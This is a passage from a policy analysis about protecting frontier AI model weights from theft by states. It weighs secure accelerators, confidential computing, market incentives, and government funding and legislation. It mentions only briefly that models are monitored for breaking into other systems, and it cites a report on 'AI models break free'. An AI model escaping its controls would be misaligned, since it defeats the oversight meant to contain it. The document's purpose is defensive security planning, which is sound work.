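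These numbers are only illustrative, but they show the difference between cheap preparations and expensive ones. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. At $30 billion and the same odds, the harm prevented would have to be $300 billion to justify the spending. The argument easily supports chip requirements, research and pilots. Justifying full-scale construction would take stronger evidence that the danger is close, and Nevo sensibly puts it after a feasibility study and prototypes.

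### Reasons to wait

AI may soon do much of the design work. It already writes proofs that recently took specialists years, and chip design consists largely of tasks that software can check. In the schedule above, design takes 24 months and everything after tape-out takes another 24. If AI makes design s times faster, the total in months is

T = 24/s + 24

Doubling the speed of design cuts the total from 48 months to 36. A tenfold speedup cuts it to 26.4 months, but faster design alone cannot bring it below 24. AI may also shorten testing and factory planning, but wafers must still go through every manufacturing step, and builders must still pour concrete and install cooling.

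This objection is stronger than it first appears. A developer that waited until December 2028 and then got the tenfold speedup would be running at SL5 by about March 2031. One that started now and worked at today's speed would finish in December 2030, less than three months earlier. But an early starter can use better tools as they arrive. If AI doubled the early starter's design speed from the beginning, that developer would finish in December 2029, about 15 months ahead of the one that waited.

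Waiting for AI to speed up chip design also creates a timing problem. The systems that speed it up most may be the ones states most want to steal. If a developer starts work on the hardware only once it has such a system, it will have to protect the system without that hardware during the two years of manufacture, installation and activation.

A design made now may be obsolete by the time anyone needs it. Digital's VAX kernel lost its market this way, and a cluster of secure accelerators bought in 2029 could be too slow for the leading models of 2032. The best protection is to invest in parts that change slowly, such as the root of trust, memory-encryption engines and written requirements, rather than stockpile finished accelerators. Early versions can still be useful after they are replaced. The CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*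 acknowledges that early users of Morello found it immature and sometimes unstable, but says it provided the knowledge needed to refine CHERI for commercial chips. The alliance exists to promote CHERI, though the later RISC-V designs give its claim some support.

Nobody knows when SL5 will become necessary, and that can be a reason to wait. The next table compares starting now with starting two years later, assuming that each program takes four years and AI does not speed up the work.

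| SL5 becomes necessary at the end of | Time without it if work starts in December 2026 | Time without it if work starts in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2030 | None | 2 years |
| 2031 | None | 1 year |
| 2032 or later | None | None |

An early start prevents up to two years of exposure if the need arises before the end of 2032, but has no such benefit if it arises later. A developer that expects to need SL5 only in the late 2030s would do better to wait for improved designs. A developer that considers 2030 a serious possibility can limit its losses by spending in stages. Writing requirements and building prototypes costs relatively little, and the developer and chip maker can review the evidence again before tape-out, when the large manufacturing costs begin.

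Lesser measures may also be enough. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was sufficient, and in a 2026 report RAND considers SL5 achievable today for inference. This is a strong reason not to wait for new accelerators before protecting a finished model, but a weaker one for a research cluster. The inference claim rests on a proposed architecture that still needs testing, since RAND also recommends that interested organizations begin detailed design and prototyping.

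Developers can mostly carry out lesser security measures and early chip work at the same time. In 2024, RAND judged that companies could complete most of its urgent recommendations, such as reducing the number of people with access and consolidating copies of the weights, within about a year. RAND generally advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, but it advises organizations that must climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures of the higher levels in parallel. A developer at SL3 that may need SL5 by 2030 would therefore send requirements to chip makers while its security team is still working on SL4.

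## Whether commercial demand will produce state-grade chips

A chip maker has more reason to build the security features an AI developer requires if other customers want them too. Confidential computing already has many commercial buyers. How much their spending helps an SL5 developer depends on whether those buyers fear the same attacks.

### How NVIDIA's GPU work began

At an industry workshop in October 2025, elsiejang1 heard that NVIDIA had begun researching confidential computing on GPUs six years earlier (about 2019) because one customer asked for it. Microsoft's published accounts fit the date but don't confirm the reason. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had collaborated with NVIDIA for three years. *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes how Microsoft researchers proposed protected GPUs and then worked with NVIDIA to build them, but it doesn't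 mention a request. Microsoft may well have been the customer, but that is a guess.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Microsoft researchers publish Graviton, a design for TEEs on GPUs |
| About 2019 | NVIDIA starts its research, reportedly at one customer's request |
| About 2020 | NVIDIA and Microsoft start working together |
| March 2022 | Microsoft invites cloud customers to try a partial version on NVIDIA's A100 |
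| July 2023 | NVIDIA releases the full version for the H100 to early users |
| February 2024 | NVIDIA makes it generally available |

PC Perspective's *Confidential GPU Computing, NVIDIA’s Cloud Gets An Azure Lining* (2022) gives the date of the A100 trial. For copy protection, NVIDIA's GPUs could already keep decrypted Hollywood films in a region of memory that other parts of the chip couldn't copy from, and the company's engineers adapted this idea to customers' data. The A100 version kept data secret but didn't hide the program or detect tampering. The engineers requested the hardware for the full version late in the H100's development and NVIDIA still included it, so a chip maker can evidently accommodate a late request when it wants to.

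If the workshop story is right, a request from one customer, Microsoft, led to a finished product in about five years. Microsoft also shaped the result by asking for protection that wouldn't slow the GPU much, raise its power consumption or require major changes to its design. Those conditions are sensible for a cloud business, but they count against encrypting HBM, which takes power and chip area. Microsoft's researchers also wanted encryption on all traffic between GPUs, but Hopper's eight-GPU mode left it out, and customers had to wait for Blackwell.

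### Who wants confidential AI

Consumer AI services are the most visible source of demand. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta all run private AI clouds, which process users' requests on servers designed to keep the operator from looking inside. It says OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building them too.

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the service to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes. Apple asked for more than standard confidential computing:

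- a permanent, tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the service
- attestation that relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data
- a separate confidential virtual machine for the keys, with no direct contact with outside input
- publication of all the software for inspection

The second item matters most for SL5. A thief who used an attack like TEE.fail to steal one vendor's signing key should not be able to impersonate a server that requires keys from two vendors. Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the host software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, promise that the advances will benefit all of Google's cloud customers. If so, customers without Apple's bargaining power will get some of what Apple negotiated.

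Companies in regulated industries have a different motive, which is to protect personal data. Bosch trains driving software on street recordings that show faces and license plates. European privacy law allows this without everyone's consent only if no less intrusive method would work, and confidential computing helps Bosch limit who and what can see the recordings. The Royal Bank of Canada was another early partner, according to Microsoft's *Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*. Banks can use the technology to search their combined records for fraud without showing each other their customers' data, and hospitals can pool patient data for drug research. Suppliers are still entering this market, and *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reported one launch in September.

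Foreign data centers create commercial demand for protection against threats closer to those SL5 addresses. A 2025 US executive order promotes exports of complete AI systems, from chips to applications, and requires proposals to include security measures for the models. elsiejang1 points out that local employees or the host government could threaten American weights held abroad. In its security terms for partner countries, OpenAI reserves the right to approve access and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain sites.

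*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. The model's builder signs a set of conditions, which a key service checks before releasing the decryption key. The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change. OPAQUE's slogan is that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas most confidential AI products protect the customer.

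OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. Its public test suite has 91 cases, but they use made-up hardware evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. The standard also offers no defense against stolen attestation keys. It is a good sign that model owners want control over weights outside their own buildings, but it provides no evidence that this control would withstand a state attacker.

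AI developers have themselves asked for more secure chips. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls for accelerators that prove their identity, and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach a GPU the developer has authorized. It describes the existing technology as nascent and success as "far from given". OpenAI has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align partners' hardware with the company's trusted-computing requirements. Governments are potential customers too. In a letter on national computing needs, OpenAI argued that the United States must have secure computers to run the best models for cyber defense.

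Export rules could add legal pressure for more secure chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require makers of export-controlled AI chips to include a way to verify the chips' location. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader set of mechanisms that would let an accelerator enforce international rules on its own use. Location checks need little more than a root of trust, but these broader rules would have to hold even when the chip's owner wants to break them and has unlimited time alone with the hardware. A chip built for that purpose would need much of the physical protection that SL5 requires.

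### Where commercial needs stop short

Most of these buyers worry about a curious administrator, a hacked cloud account or another customer on the same machine. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists protection against insider attacks and separation between workloads among the reasons to buy. It also mentions servers in unattended places, where a thief could reach the hardware. These servers create commercial demand for physical protection, but a buyer with servers in a shop or a cell tower is usually more worried about burglars than intelligence services.

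Even Apple, which is unusually demanding, has an easier problem than protecting model weights. Its service keeps no user data after answering a request, and its design tries to stop an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. If a spy takes over one of a service's 10,000 servers, the spy sees about 0.01 percent of the requests while the intrusion lasts, but gets all of the weights if that server holds a complete model. Spreading users across more machines therefore limits how much user data one intrusion exposes, but it also adds places from which the weights can be stolen.

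Demand for privacy may not lead companies to change their chips. Google's *Private AI Compute*, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs, which had no accelerator-level confidential computing a month earlier. Google uses AMD's hardware TEE for the CPU work. For the TPUs, it relies on a hardened platform with properties it calls "comparable to a typical TEE". Administrators cannot log in to the TPU machines and run commands, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The security firm NCC Group reviewed the service for several months and found a timing leak that could sometimes identify users, which Google considered low risk. Because Google could launch the service without a full TEE in its accelerator, the service gave it less reason to build one.

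The table compares what commercial customers pay for with what SL5 requires. The last column is a judgment about the next few generations of chips.

| Feature | Commercial demand | Will the market supply what SL5 needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the cloud operator's software | Strong | Mostly; it is already on sale |
| Attestation of chips and software | Strong | Mostly, though stolen keys remain a problem |
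| Encrypted links across a rack | Strong, because large models need many GPUs | Yes |
| The same protection across thousands of chips | Some, from AI developers | Probably, but slowly |
| Accelerators that don't rely on the CPU's TEE | Limited | Uncertain |
| CPU memory that resists interposers | Some, from foreign and unattended sites | Possibly |
| Encrypted HBM and enclosures that erase keys | Very little | Unlikely without a specific order |
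| Protection against composition attacks | Very little | Unlikely without a specific order |
| Inspection of finished chips for hidden circuits | Mainly military | Unlikely |

The market has made rapid progress on the first few rows. Microsoft's 2022 trial offered virtual machines with up to four A100s, and NVIDIA now treats a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs as one protected domain. This growth gave customers the room they needed to run bigger models at good speed, but vendors continued to exclude serious physical attacks from their security promises. Several more years of the same demand would probably give an SL5 developer larger protected clusters, but not chips that withstand attacks by a specialist laboratory.

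### Why useful protection may not get built

Nevo gives two reasons to doubt that the market will provide enough security. AI companies bear only part of the harm from a successful attack, and each fears falling behind if it alone spends heavily on security. To illustrate the first, Nevo describes a foreign state that plants backdoors in a model to use in wartime, which wouldn't reduce the developer's peacetime profits.

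Suppose preparation costs $2 billion and has a 10 percent chance of preventing a theft, as in the earlier calculation. The theft would do $100 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $10 billion. These are illustrative figures. The developer's expected saving is

10% × $10 billion = $1 billion

so it keeps its money. For society as a whole, the expected saving is $10 billion, five times the cost.

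A developer might bear more than a tenth of the harm, because its leading model may account for most of the company's value. If its private loss exceeded $20 billion, the same investment would pay for itself. This is a good reason to expect companies to defend themselves against competitors, but it applies less to a state that uses a stolen model for espionage or weapons research without taking the developer's customers. Frontier models also lose their commercial lead within months, though their dangerous capabilities may remain a threat for years.

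Competition discourages some defenses much more than others. Apple advertises privacy, so its spending on secure servers can attract customers. A rule that makes researchers wait a day for approval of new code attracts no customers, and a rival without it can run more experiments. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Chip makers then had little reason to expect orders for anything close to SL5.

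Buyers also struggle to tell good security from bad. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that if buyers can't distinguish sound used cars from defective ones, they offer an average price for both, and owners of sound cars stop selling. A chip maker that spends heavily on tamper resistance faces the same problem if customers can compare only marketing claims. Customers can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, but a specialist laboratory may need months to find out whether anyone can extract a key. TEE.fail exposed a weakness in systems that companies had already bought.

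Finally, few companies supply AI chips, and in early 2026 a customer dissatisfied with NVIDIA's on-chip protection apparently had no equivalent to switch to. Having few suppliers also has an advantage, since persuading two or three companies could change most of the world's AI chips.

A chip maker has to consider customers who don't want the feature as well as those who do. Suppose a protection lowers the value of every chip by a fraction c, because it takes up space or power. If a share s of sales goes to buyers who want it, they must together pay a premium of at least

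premium = c / s

for the chip maker to break even. With c at 2 percent and s at 5 percent, those buyers would have to pay 40 percent more. If half of all buyers wanted the feature, 4 percent would be enough. Designing the circuits so that other customers can switch them off helps too. If c fell to 0.5 percent, the original 5 percent of buyers would pay a premium of 10 percent. The formula explains why broad commercial demand is so valuable for the features it covers, and why a few SL5 developers would find the remaining ones expensive.

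### Security costs beside $740 billion of spending

Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). Including a fifth company could bring the total to $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026).

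A $2 billion research program would be 0.27 percent of $740 billion. Lost performance could cost much more. NVIDIA measured a performance loss of 1 to 7.5 percent when it tested confidential mode on eight GPUs. If all $740 billion bought computing capacity and every machine ran in that mode, the lost capacity would be worth between $7.4 billion and $55.5 billion. This calculation is deliberately extreme because much of the money pays for buildings and ordinary cloud services, and most machines will never hold a frontier model.

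A single protected cluster of 500 Rubin racks is a more realistic example. At an illustrative price of $5 million per rack, including installation, the cluster would cost $2.5 billion. The example assumes the racks last five years.

| Cost of protection | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent slowdown for five years | 2% × $2.5 billion | $50 million |
| 7.5 percent slowdown for five years | 7.5% × $2.5 billion | $188 million |
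| Six months out of use | One tenth of its working life | $250 million |

A six-month delay costs more than the larger slowdown, even before counting lost sales or a rival's progress. A developer would therefore care a great deal about being able to switch to SL5 without shutting down its cluster. Research that shortened the switch by three months would save $125 million on this cluster alone.

These figures weaken the argument that the industry can't afford secure hardware. They also help explain why companies may not pursue it voluntarily. A $2 billion research budget is small, but the companies would have to accept slower or later machines while competing with each other, and investors are already nervous about the spending's effect on cash flow.

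### What would change chip makers' plans

The largest AI developers have more bargaining power than the customer who reportedly prompted NVIDIA's work. Anthropic has committed to up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026). If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 5 gigawatts would power more than 3 million chips. Amazon's chip business had annualized revenue of just over $20 billion at the time. If a protection reduced every chip's value by 2 percent, a customer that accounted for a third of Trainium sales could offset the entire loss by paying a premium of only 6 percent.

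Several developers could also jointly promise to buy chips that pass a test. Technology companies did something similar in 2022, when Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others pledged $925 million to buy carbon removal before much was available. A chip agreement could specify a number of accelerators, a price premium and an independent laboratory with a fixed budget for trying to extract the weights. The companies would pay only if the laboratory failed. This would address both the buyers' lack of information and the small size of the market, and no participant would fall behind the others by paying more. Lawyers would have to check that competitors could buy together without breaking antitrust law.

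AI developers can also design their own chips, but Google's TPUs show that this doesn't guarantee better security. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) promoted the chip's performance per watt but mentioned no security features, though it had called for them in accelerators two years earlier. The chip may still have some, but OpenAI would probably have mentioned weight protection at launch if it had been a main goal.

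OpenAI and Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models, while the schedule for 2029 assumes 24 months. If design took nine months and the later stages didn't change, a developer could start at the end of March 2027 and still have an SL5 cluster by the end of 2029. Its engineers would need to fit memory encryption and the proofs for critical circuits into those nine months, and the nine-month figure may exclude earlier planning. Even so, a developer with its own chip program may be able to start much later than one that waits for a general-purpose GPU. A practical first step would be to set security requirements for Jalapeño's successors.

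Insurance looks less promising. An insurer could offer lower premiums for tested hardware, as it does for buildings with sprinklers, but it needs data on losses to set the price, and successful state thefts often stay secret. A single theft could also cost more than a company's policy would cover. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain large state-backed attacks.

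Liability has led companies in the payments industry to buy more secure hardware. In 2015, American card networks made merchants liable for counterfeit-card fraud if their terminals couldn't read chips, and many bought new terminals to avoid paying for the fraud. Card fraud, however, appears on a statement within weeks. Someone harmed by a stolen model might never learn of the theft or be able to trace an attack to those weights, and the harm could exceed everything the developer owns. Liability would work better if it depended on whether the company had used specified protections, which a court can check before a catastrophe happens.

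A legal requirement would address competition most directly, because rivals would have to accept the same slowdown. Lawmakers could limit it to chips that hold the most capable models, or make it a condition for exporting weights to foreign data centers. Chip makers could also use the requirement to estimate how many protected chips they would sell. But a rule might require "confidential computing" without specifying the attacks it must withstand. Today's products would already satisfy such a rule, so it would give their makers no reason to do the harder work of defending against physical attacks.

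## Governments and other funders that could pay for the work

A law requiring tamper-resistant accelerators would accomplish little if nobody knew how to build them. Governments can pay for the research, as the UK did with Digital Security by Design. They can also order the first products or build secure facilities themselves. Sella Nevo has written the most detailed plan for the United States.

### Nevo's plan for a national sprint

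In Nevo's proposal, the White House's National Security Council and its science office would coordinate the other agencies for two to three years.

| Task | Agencies | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Fund secure components, cluster-wide protection and confidential computing |
| Anti-tamper technology | The small-business grant programs and the agencies that own the technology | Help companies build it into ordinary hardware; license or release government designs |
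| Hardware testing | CISA or CAISI | Run testbeds where specialists attack AI hardware |
| Software | DARPA | Rewrite insecure code automatically; start a formal-verification program for frontier AI |
| Software audits | NSA and CISA | Give AI and cloud companies better ways to analyze their code |
| Supply chain | Commerce Department | Track components from the factory to the data center |
| Facilities | Defense or Energy Department | Study feasibility, build pilots, then build at full scale |
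| Attack exercises | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Try to break into important AI systems every quarter |

CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models.

Releasing anti-tamper technology may be the cheapest item on the list. The US military has worked for decades to stop enemies from taking apart captured weapons to learn how they work, but it has been reluctant to share some of the results. Engineers designing an enclosure for an accelerator could save years by starting from sensors that government laboratories have already tried to defeat. They would still have to solve the cooling problem, because a GPU draws a kilowatt for years, whereas a missile's electronics run for only minutes.

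The small-business programs are poorly suited to funding anything inside the chip because their grants rarely exceed a few million dollars. That would pay for a prototype enclosure, but designing a leading accelerator costs hundreds of millions.

The target for hardware research is technology readiness level 5 or higher, and a component at that level can still be far from a commercial chip. After that, the government could require companies to adopt the technology, reward them for doing so or leave the decision to them. The plan therefore funds research but doesn't guarantee any orders. CHERI has been stuck at that stage since Arm delivered Morello.

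The facilities would come in three steps. A feasibility study would look for government and commercial buildings worth converting. Small inference-only pilots would then test individual SL5 components, train staff and run sensitive work for government clients. The last step would be full-scale sites, which the government would own and run together with companies, as it does with the national laboratories.

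Nevo estimates the cost of only the last step, at tens of billions of dollars. A pilot could be far cheaper. Ten Rubin racks would cost $50 million at an illustrative $5 million each, and their 720 GPUs would have about 207 terabytes of HBM, enough for dozens of copies of a two-terabyte model. Guards, construction and custom equipment would cost extra, but the total would probably stay below 1 or 2 percent of the cost of a full-scale site. Rosen and Covino's memo on AI and national security, *After Mythos*, also recommends a small inference pilot, partly because nobody knows what the advanced measures cost.

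### Programs that already exist

Several government programs overlap with Nevo's list, though none has SL5 as its goal.

| Program | Announced | Goal | Bearing on SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's SSITH | 2017 | Processors that block whole classes of software attack | Direct, for safer hosts |
| DARPA's GAPS | 2019 | Physically enforced separation of data with different sensitivity | Direct, for transfers across an isolated boundary |
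| DARPA's PROVERS | 2023 | Formal proofs that ordinary engineers can maintain | Related |
| DARPA's TRACTOR | 2024 | Automatic translation of C code into Rust | Related |
| NSA's AI Security Center | 2023 | Advice and threat information for AI users and developers | Related |
| Energy Department's AI sites | 2025 | Land and power for private data centers | Related |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Testing models and researching safeguards | Related |
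| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about what AI systems do | Related |

SSITH produced the clearest test result. From July to October 2020, DARPA invited outside hackers to attack the program's prototype processors, which included a version of CHERI. More than 580 people took part and found ten vulnerabilities, which is encouraging for designs fresh from research. But the processors ran on reprogrammable chips in Amazon's cloud, so nobody could attack them physically, and the hackers had three months, while a state would have years to try.

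GAPS addresses the boundary of a weight enclave. In one GAPS project, Peraton Labs built tools that split a C program into parts that run on separate machines, based on which data developers have marked as sensitive. The tools also generate the code that passes approved data between the parts. An AI developer could use the same idea to put a guard between the code that handles weights and everything else. The tools would first need to support Python and far larger programs.

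Earlier work gives both software programs a good basis. In HACMS, a DARPA program that began in 2012, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers who started with control of one compartment couldn't break out of it to reach the flight controls. PROVERS tries to make proofs like seL4's practical for ordinary projects, and AI agents have since done much of that job. TRACTOR would help most with device drivers, where Li and colleagues found Rust more effective than CHERI. Since AI models can now translate code themselves, TRACTOR's most useful result may be a way to check that the translation behaves like the original.

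These programs are small by the AI industry's standards. DARPA gave the University of Michigan $3.6 million for one of the SSITH designs. A grant of that size can pay for a research prototype but not for a competitive accelerator.

The NSA's AI Security Center has published advice on deploying AI systems and protecting their data. Its budget is secret. It could contribute most by telling developers how foreign intelligence services break in, since few companies can find that out alone.

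The Energy Department chose four of its sites in 2025 for private AI data centers, mainly to speed up construction and power supply. Its laboratories have more relevant experience. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory has since moved Venado to a classified network. An inference pilot therefore looks realistic, because a company has already agreed to let its model run in a government building. The agreement doesn't show that Venado would meet SL5, which also requires the chips to resist an intruder.

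The UK programs are less relevant to the hardware that still needs to be developed, because neither set out to stop someone from opening a GPU. The government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, mostly to evaluate models. ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI. That program's tools could help engineers write specifications for firmware, but it focuses on how AI systems behave.

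### What the US government has decided

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* comes closest to adopting SL5 as policy. It calls for data centers that can run AI on the government's most sensitive data and withstand attacks by the most capable states. It assigns the technical standards to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. The plan covers only military and intelligence use, so it excludes companies' own research clusters. NIST's draft analysis of AI data centers, published a year later, still set no security levels.

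Congress made part of this binding in December 2025 through *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The section requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover model weights, source code and training methods. Its strictest tier must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a category that includes classified networks.

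The section covers only AI that the department acquires, while the draft SL5 standard is mainly about a model that a developer keeps for its own research. A developer could therefore secure the Pentagon's copy and leave its own internal systems unchanged. The department must also weigh the benefit of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, which gives contractors an argument against any measure that delays researchers.

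*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by states. The agency may offer computing resources to companies that choose to help with the guidance, and companies don't have to follow it.

Neither section provides money. An authorization act sets policy and permits spending, but Congress supplies the funds separately in appropriations acts. Section 1513 calls only for a plan that identifies "resource requirements and funding mechanisms".

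Bills for fiscal year 2027 would go a little further. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a three-year pilot in which the NSA's AI Security Center would share intelligence with frontier developers. The center would also open a research testbed to companies and universities. The testbed resembles the one Nevo wants, though the committee mentions testing models before release and not attacks on hardware. The committee's spending details are classified. The House version would write the center into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*.

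The next defense authorization act was also unfinished in mid-October, when the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A separate Senate bill would create reporting rules and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

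The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for committee use on November 15, although the fiscal year had begun on October 1. Any new hardware program that depends on this bill for funding has to wait until it passes.

| Item | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's support for CHERI | More than $30 million | Spent |
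| Digital Security by Design | £83.5 million from the UK government | Program finished |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Budget announced |
| NSA testbed and threat-sharing pilot | Classified | Proposed in a Senate bill |
| CAISI's whole budget | At least $84 million a year | Requested by Rosen and Covino |
| Inference pilot | No estimate | Proposed |
| Full-scale SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Proposed by Nevo |

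Governments have publicly paid for research on the scale of tens of millions of dollars, and the sums in the billions are all proposals. Secret budgets may also contain relevant work, since the intelligence agencies alone requested $81.9 billion for 2027.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, adds no clear duty to protect weights. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. These controls mostly concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems.

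The accord could still become useful. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the task force could include weight security in them. NVIDIA signed the accord, so the talks could also cover what developers need from its chips.

### Nonprofits, philanthropists and startups

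The group behind the SL5 draft is a technology lab that is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. More than 100 security specialists have contributed, and the lab hopes to have a technical path to secure data centers by 2028. A mock data center is a good way to find out whether researchers can do their jobs inside a weight enclave, and it could test the claim that a developer can switch to SL5 in six months. It can show that a chip resists physical attack only if someone supplies a chip designed to do so.

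The SL5 Task Force also plans to propose research partnerships to agencies such as DARPA. That would suit both sides, because DARPA has money but no AI cluster, and the project has access to developers but can't pay for chips. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a post by multipliercg recruiting people to start new projects in the field, says a second group, Intelligence Security Lab, is working on highly secure clusters.

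Philanthropy pays for much of the thinking behind these efforts. Gifts from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, helped pay for RAND's report on governing AI security. Foundations can make a grant in weeks without requiring a security clearance or a vote in Congress. A few million dollars is enough to draft a protection profile for accelerators or to hire a laboratory to probe one GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both projects would be valuable, but they have no obvious commercial sponsor.

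One drawback is that a few funders may support the people who write a security standard, the people who review it and the people who argue for making it law. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, but a government or chip maker deciding whether to spend billions on SL5 should still want a review from someone those funders don't support.

Startups bring more money but need customers soon. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in 2025, and SCI Semiconductor raised £5 million to support its CHERI microcontrollers. Venture investors will back a product that many companies might buy, such as model testing or key management for confidential computing, but they have less reason to back an enclosure that five AI developers might need in 2030. A government promise to buy the first hundred enclosures would make them a reasonable investment.

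### Grants, orders, facilities and rules

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then designs three regimes for AI developers and compares them with voluntary cooperation.

| Model | How it works | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
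|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that can inspect, fine and suspend high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Only approved developers can sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium audits members and can expel them | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies choose their own security and get help from agencies | Low | Low | Low |

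The ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, and nobody has tried any of the three regimes on AI developers. The order of the ratings is plausible. Mitch and colleagues expect only the first regime to set and enforce requirements strong enough for state attackers, because companies can leave the other two when the rules become expensive.

Current US policy combines the second and fourth models. Section 1513 works through federal contracts, and the accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that Congress wants the Pentagon to add the new framework to its purchasing rules and to CMMC, its scheme for assessing contractors' cybersecurity. Contracts give the Pentagon limited leverage. In 2025 it signed AI agreements worth up to $200 million each with several leading developers. If meeting SL5 cost $2 billion, a developer would be better off giving up its contract.

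All of RAND's models assume that companies could buy what the rules require. Companies could buy only some of what SL5 requires, so a government would also have to help create the rest. The best way to do this depends on the product.

Grants suit research whose result is uncertain and useful to everyone, such as checking task sequences during training or detecting poisoned data, because a company that solved either problem would capture little of the benefit. Grants are also the right way to pay laboratories that attack chips to test their security, since a laboratory that depends on the chip maker's fees has a reason to test less aggressively.

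Purchase commitments suit equipment that engineers know how to build but nobody has ordered. The government pays only if the product passes a test, so the supplier bears the risk of failure. This works well for products a supplier can sell separately, such as diodes, fast filters and enclosures, but poorly for features inside a mass-market chip, because a government would be a very small customer. If an unpopular protection reduced a chipmaker's yearly sales of $200 billion by 2 percent, a government buying 100 racks that normally sell for $500 million would have to pay nine times that price to cover the loss. The government would do better to pay for the design work directly.

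A government-owned facility can provide powers of arrest, intelligence about foreign spies and staff clearances, which private developers lack or can't easily get. But a government that built at full scale now would fill the site with today's chips, which trust the CPU and don't resist serious physical attack. A pilot makes sense immediately because its purpose is to find such weaknesses. Full-scale construction should wait for better chips, or at least allow for installing them later.

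Rules requiring secure accelerators work best once the hardware is on sale. A requirement to use accelerators that no one sells would either stop frontier training or, more likely, lead to many exemptions. Lawmakers could instead announce the requirement early and start it only after two suppliers have passed an independent test. Chip makers would then know that the market was coming, and the first to pass would not be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Suppliers could all stall, however, so the law would also need a final date for the requirement to take effect.

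### Secrecy

Some of the most useful knowledge is classified for good reason. If the government published its best anti-tamper designs, foreign engineers could study them before attacking American weapons. But the NSA may also classify the guidance it publishes under section 6601, which would keep it from most of the engineers who design accelerators.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether a program works. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with companies, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc".

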